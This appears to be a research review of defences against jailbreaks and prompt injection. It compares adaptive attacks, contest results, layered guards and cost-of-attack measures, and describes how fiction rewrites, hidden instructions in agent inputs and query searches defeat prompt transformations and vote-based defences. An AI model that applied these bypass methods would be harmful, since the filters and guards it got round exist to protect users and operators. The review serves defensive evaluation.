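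The two printed examples concern a disinformation campaign and a stolen-car operation. In both, the harm lies mostly in organisation and tactics, which are easy to carry over from fiction. A request that depends on exact technical detail might lose more of its harmful content when rewritten as fiction. Some rewritten requests may also resemble what a real game designer would ask, so a model that refuses them might refuse honest users too. Golchin and Wetter didn't test how models treat such honest requests.

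These doubts affect the size of the increase more than its existence. Even if half the successful responses had lost the original harm, the averages would still be about 43% and 40%, far above the rates for the original requests. The worked examples came from AdvBench and HarmBench, so this study also has an overlap between the data used to design its method and the data used to test it. However, a later version reports that the findings also hold on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the method.

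An input transformation tested as a defence on AdvBench may therefore owe some of its success to alarming words that real attackers would avoid. AlcaTRAz leaves the user's words in place, so a model can still react to them. Of the 1,120 requests used to test AlcaTRAz, 520 came from AdvBench. Testing the same rule on reworded versions of those requests would show how much its success depends on the original wording.

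### A sounder test

Evaluations of detectors already use some of the remedies. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes a single threshold for flagging prompts, and leaves out a whole dataset at a time. A similar test for a learned transformation could work like this:

1. Group the near-duplicate requests, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.
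2. Divide the attack families in the same way, by principle and not by name, so that two role-play attacks stay together.
3. Run the search on the training requests and training families only. Choose the settings on a separate part of the training data.
4. Freeze the rule, the number of attempts, the response length and the judges' instructions before looking at any test result.
5. Test all four combinations of seen and new requests with seen and new attack families, with and without the defence. For the cells with seen requests or seen families, use attack prompts that played no part in the search.
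6. Score the responses with the judge used in the search and with a second judge from another model family. Have people read a random sample, including defended responses that both judges considered safe.

The table below uses invented numbers to show what such a test might find. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the defence, then with it.

| Requests | Attack families | Judge used in the search | Second judge |
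|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 60% → 12% | 55% → 20% |
| New | Seen | 61% → 18% | 56% → 26% |
| Seen | New | 58% → 41% | 52% → 42% |
| New | New | 59% → 44% | 53% → 45% |

A team that published only the top left result would report that its defence cut attacks by 48 points. With new requests and new attack families, the cut is only 8 points under the second judge. Under the first judge, the cut shrinks from 48 points to 43 with new requests alone, and to 17 with new attack families alone. The rule is mostly fitted to how the training attacks are built, so its designers should add more attack families to the training set before they add more requests.

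The second judge is only a partial check, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several behaviours but were consistently wrong by human standards. One judge was right on 54% of the responses overall, but on only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. People therefore need to read some responses even when the judges agree.

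Any baseline should be tuned as much as the defence, by scoring the same number of candidate patterns on the same training prompts. This includes random punctuation, which is missing from AlcaTRAz's tests. The attacks should get a tuning budget too, and a complete evaluation would also let an attacker optimise against the defence's frozen rule.

Results should report harm and benign utility separately. Some benign prompts should be as long and elaborate as the attacks, such as code, documents and honest role play. In the invented example, the defence might lower the share of short questions answered well from 90% to 88%, but the share of coding tasks solved from 72% to 51%. Averaging the two would understate the loss for an operator whose users are mostly programmers.

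A combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Reš and colleagues weight harm and usefulness equally, which they describe as a reporting convention, and they also report the two separately. From their averages, AlcaTRAz scores 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90, and Llama Guard scores 5.35 − 7.52 = −2.17. If harm counted 2.3 times as much as usefulness, Llama Guard would come out slightly ahead, even though it blocks nearly every harmless question.

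## Attackers who know the transformation, and the case for using it as one layer

Nearly all the defence results so far come from tests on attack prompts that predate the defence. A real attacker can send a prompt to the defended system, read the answer and try again. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers had mostly reported rates near zero. Three of the 12 transform the prompt: RPO, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. An operator may still want a transformation as a low-overhead extra layer, but it has to stop something that the other layers miss.

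### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works at all, rather than how much computation it takes to beat, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computation. They tested RPO on HarmBench requests with two automated attackers. One was GCG, which needs the model's weights, and the other was a language model they trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that worked. The language model was given the methods section of the RPO paper and had 32 sessions of five tries at each request. Its reward depended partly on the probabilities that the target gave to a harmful answer, so this attacker also had more information than an ordinary customer would.

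With the suffix in place, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and the trained attacker 98%, so the suffix can have protected at most 2% of requests from the trained attacker. In the designers' own HarmBench tests of the suffix, PAIR had succeeded on between 5% and 33% of requests.

The other two transformations protect against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles messages, travel plans and office tasks while outside text contains a hidden instruction meant to redirect it. They compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The search used the agent's responses to improve its next attempt, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

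| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching | Search, no defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 21% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 25% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 4% | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise this as a rise from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. Without any added defence, that model let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks by only two percentage points. So Spotlighting gave little protection here even against an attacker who didn't adapt, and the low rates for fixed attacks mostly reflect the models. Hines and colleagues found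 much stronger protection, in tests where the hidden instructions all asked for a single keyword.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception that the headline result omits. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in about 22 fewer of the 80 scenarios, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The median number of queries to a first success rose from 58 to 73.5, but this understates the change because it excludes scenarios where the search failed. With Spotlighting, the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, so the median over all of them must be above 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger query budget would break this combination too. They may be right, but forcing the attacker to use more queries is part of what supporters claim the defence does.

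On Gemini the effect was negligible. The median number of queries was 13 with no defence and 14 with either transformation.

A search for attack prompts gives only a lower bound on the best prompt's success rate against the defended system. But if that bound is 95% or more, the defence can't have helped much.

### What the attacker needs to know

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote hidden instructions for AgentDojo scenarios, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, and they beat every challenge at least once.

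The organisers did not tell participants which defences were running, or whether there were any. Under Reš and colleagues' classification, the participants were defence-unaware attackers, the weakest kind, yet they succeeded more often than the automated search. Between them, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% with 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the participants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. But the best participant who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

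An attacker evidently doesn't have to know the transformation if they can see how the defended system responds, though knowing it helps. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without details of the defence and 95% with them. Keeping a rule secret would therefore give an operator some protection, though much less than the static tests suggest.

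The contest also gives success rates per submission for the same scenario with and without each defence. With Spotlighting, the rate rose on four of the six models. It rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Participants may have reused prompts that had worked elsewhere, and nobody controlled how skilled each challenge's participants were, so this isn't good evidence that Spotlighting weakens a model. Still, a strong protective effect should have lowered the rate on most models.

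### SmoothLLM against adapted attacks

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against a version of GCG adapted to it, and concluded that the defence resists such attacks. GCG needs gradients, and a majority vote over randomly edited copies of a prompt doesn't provide usable ones, so the adapted attack has to optimise against an approximation of the defence. The random-resizing defence for images had also survived its designers' tests before Athalye and colleagues broke it this way. When the input is text, attackers have the easier option of using a method that doesn't need gradients.

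Zheng, Pang and colleagues took that approach in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024). Their attack searches for a set of example conversations to put before the request, and they report success rates above 80% on two Llama models even with SmoothLLM in place.

The two claims are compatible because they involve very different attackers. Character edits easily break GCG's exact strings, but a set of readable examples presumably still makes sense for the most part after one character in ten has changed. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient attacks on language models generally unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. Resistance to adapted GCG is therefore a fairly weak guarantee, even if the experiment behind it was sound.

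The vote makes the gap wider. With ten copies, the binomial formula gives these chances for a single submission:

| Share of altered copies that succeed | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 97% |

If an attacker raises the share of a prompt's edited copies that still succeed from 30% to 80%, the defence goes from nearly always working to nearly always failing. PAIR's prompts succeeded against SmoothLLM on 39% of requests to Vicuna without having been selected to survive edits, so a search that did select for this would have a good starting point.

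Robey and colleagues' argument that the attacker does most of the computation depends on GCG's searches being long. If a search on readable text needs only 800 queries, the attacker sends 800 prompts and the defender has to generate 8,000 answers, ten for each prompt.

### The case for a weak layer

The usual reply is that a layer doesn't have to stop determined attackers to be useful. Many people who try to misuse a model will paste in a jailbreak they found online and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for detectors, which they call limited but still useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks. A transformation could be useful in the same way.

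There is also an argument from multiplication. If the layers fail independently and layer i lets through a share fᵢ of attacks, the share that gets through all of them is

$$f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_k$$

If each layer failed independently, two filters that let through 18% and 16% of attacks would together let through about 3%. Adding a weak transformation that lets through 80% would reduce this to 2.3%, but would also add some text to the prompt.

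It is doubtful that the layers fail independently, because a jailbreak that fools one may fool the next for the same reason. An attacker who adapts can also keep searching until a single prompt gets past every layer, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past both single filters and combinations of them. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is at best accurate for attackers who don't adapt, and we can test whether it is accurate for them.

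### Input modification alone

In September 2026, Luo and Han tested three kinds of defence: input guards, which are classifiers that block suspicious prompts; output guards, which block harmful answers; and input modification, which covers transformations that add text to the prompt. They used five attacks, with between 5 and 80 queries per request. They chose these attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. One of the five is called Adaptive, but in this comparison it is a fixed template and suffix.

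The table shows the average relative cut in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the average relative change in AlpacaEval win rate on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Self-Reminder is manually written text that tells the model to behave responsibly. In-context defence adds ten examples of refusals.

| Defence | Cut in attack success | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| In-context defence | 12.1% | −1.5% |
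| Self-Reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| DPP suffix | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| RPO suffix | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| In-context defence, then Self-Reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Self-Reminder, in-context defence and DPP | 27.6% | −17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (an input guard) | 54.0% | −0.8% |

The two learned suffixes do almost nothing here, partly because Xiong and colleagues tuned their suffixes for other models. RPO's suffix also barely changed the success rates of most attacks when they were run only once, so repeated attempts don't explain its poor result. The handwritten texts do better, and Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, beats every transformation on both measures.

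The figure for Self-Reminder comes mostly from one attack, DSN, which adds an optimised suffix to the request. DSN's success rate fell from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5 and from 93% to 59% on Vicuna. Excluding DSN, the average reduction is about 6%. Self-Reminder's few sentences of ordinary English therefore worked well against an optimised suffix, at least on one model, but did very little against attacks that disguise the request in readable text or code.

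Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. With one run of each attack, Self-Reminder's average cut in attack success works out at about 29%, compared with 18.1% when the attacks use their whole budgets. On Vicuna, one run of SequentialBreak, which buries the request in a series of other tasks, succeeded 52% of the time without the reminder and 31% with it. After 36 queries, it had succeeded on 100% of requests without the reminder and 96% with it. None of these attackers adapted to the defence.

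### The same transformation in a stack

Luo and Han's tables allow a cleaner test because they include four sets of guards, each with and without Self-Reminder. The input guards are Prompt Guard 2 and a 20-billion-parameter safety model from OpenAI. The output guards are two or three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

| Guards | Cut in success, guards only | With Self-Reminder | Change in utility, guards only | With Self-Reminder | Guards' parameters |
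|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 82.3% | 85.6% | −7.0% | −8.1% | 20.1 billion |
| Two output guards | 83.7% | 83.7% | −7.4% | −9.2% | 15.0 billion |
| Two input, two output | 94.6% | 96.7% | −7.8% | −10.2% | 35.1 billion |
| Two input, three output | 95.9% | 97.4% | −8.2% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion |

The guards account for nearly all of the protection. Combining two input guards with two output guards leaves 5.4% of the original attack success. Multiplying their separate effects would predict about 3%, so the layers overlap somewhat. Adding the reminder to the two output guards should have cut the remaining success by nearly a fifth, but on average it made no difference, because it helped against DSN on GPT-3.5 and hurt slightly in several other cases. For example, the success rate of the Adaptive attack on Vicuna rose from 4% to 10%. Luo and Han warn that a modified prompt may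 affect how an output guard behaves. That could explain the rise, but with 100 requests it could also be chance.

In the larger stacks, the reminder seems to remove more than a third of the attacks that were still succeeding. But the figures for those stacks without the reminder are inconsistent with those for the two input guards alone, which blocked every prompt from the Adaptive attack. Adding two output guards can only block more, yet 3% of requests then succeeded on each model. The success rate also rises from zero for an attack that forbids refusal phrases. If the same input guards had seen the same prompts, these rates should have stayed at zero.

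Setting them to zero raises the reductions from the guards alone to about 95.5% and 96.4%, so the reminder adds about 1 percentage point in each stack instead of 2.1 and 1.5. Nearly all of that gain comes from SequentialBreak. With two output guards, adding the reminder lowered SequentialBreak's success rate from 20% to 9% on Vicuna and from 16% to 6% on GPT-3.5, but raised ReNeLLM's from 4% to 7% on Vicuna and from 4% to 8% on GPT-3.5. An operator worried mainly about attacks like SequentialBreak might still accept that trade-off.

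Luo and Han recommend the largest stack, which includes the reminder, for operators who put security first. They tested it on two newer models with 200 HarmBench requests. The largest stack cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4 Mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The stack with two output guards and no reminder reduced it by 92.3% and 96.1%.

On GPT-5.4 Mini, the two stacks differ by only three successes in 1,000 combinations of attack and request. The gap looks larger because DSN succeeded on only four of the 200 requests without any defence. It succeeded on one with the smaller stack, which counts as a 75% cut and lowers that stack's average reduction over the five attacks by five points. The stacks also have different output guards, so the three-success difference can't be firmly attributed to the reminder. On Gemini, SequentialBreak succeeded slightly more often against the larger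 stack (16.5%) than against the smaller one (13%).

### The price in useful answers and computation

If computation were the only consideration, adding a reminder to the prompt would be an easy decision, because it needs no extra calls and no memory for another model. Self-Reminder shortened the average response time on Llama 3.1 by half a second, presumably because the answers became shorter. The largest stack of guards, by contrast, has 43.1 billion parameters, which take up about 86 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. It is more than five times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model it protected in the timing test, and it added 2.16 seconds to the average response.

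The loss of quality is harder to accept. Self-Reminder alone reduced utility about as much as the two input guards, which stopped more than four times as large a share of attacks. SmoothLLM and PAT reduced utility even more. Luo and Han kept only the four single transformations with the best utility for the attack tests, and these two were not among them, so each must have reduced utility by more than RPO's 16.3%. PAT's result is surprising because Mo and colleagues had trained it partly on harmless questions to avoid this problem.

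Luo and Han measured the cuts in attack success on two old models that seldom resist attacks, and the utility losses on three newer ones, so the tables above don't show both for any single model. AlpacaEval can also miss unnecessary refusals. On GPT-5.4 Mini, the largest stack raised the win rate by 1.4%, but it made the system reject 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the model without a defence rejected none. Luo and Han describe the rejected prompts as extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. A pair of input guards, Prompt Guard 2 and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, rejected only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but ReNeLLM still succeeded against them on 21.5% of requests.

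Nasr and colleagues' agent tests partly differ from these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks with no defence, 75% with Spotlighting and 73% with Prompt Sandwiching, but only 39% with each of two classifiers that screen for injections. Spotlighting did, however, cut Llama 3.3's completion rate from 57% to 39%. Prompt Guard 2, which offered a good trade-off in the jailbreak tests, lowered Gemini's completion rate by about two points and the search's success rate only from 100% to 94%. How much a layer interferes with legitimate tasks depends a good deal on the model and the task, so an operator would have to measure it on their own traffic.

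### How much effort a defence should demand

If a layer is meant to make attacks take more effort, we need to know how much effort is enough. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 announcement by the security nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI combined publicly known jailbreak techniques to search for a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200.

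Safeguards can evidently make an attack much harder, at least for an attacker who uses known techniques. But FAR.AI tested whole models with whatever safeguards their developers had built, so its figures don't show how much any one layer contributed. One more query in the median search is negligible compared with the difference FAR.AI measured between models. The attacker can also switch to the model that is easier to attack.

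The differences between models are just as large for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the company Gray Swan, in which attackers given 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Fifteen tries is far fewer than 800 queries, so Gemini's rate may be higher against an attacker who keeps trying. Still, choosing a different model could change an operator's risk far more than Spotlighting did in most of Nasr and colleagues' tests.

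In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a framework for rating jailbreaks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it aims to provide a common measure of how serious attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards are. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two concern severity: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow, and how many kinds of task it works for. The other two concern likelihood and reflect the attacker's effort: how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to deploy. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

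The framework is a first version, open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. In this version, effort counts for less than the even split suggests, because the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A transformation could lower the two effort scores by making a jailbreak harder to find or to reuse. It would usually not change the capability gain, since an attacker who gets through can still use the same model abilities. Because the scale has only four steps, going from 13 queries to 14 would presumably not change the discovery score.
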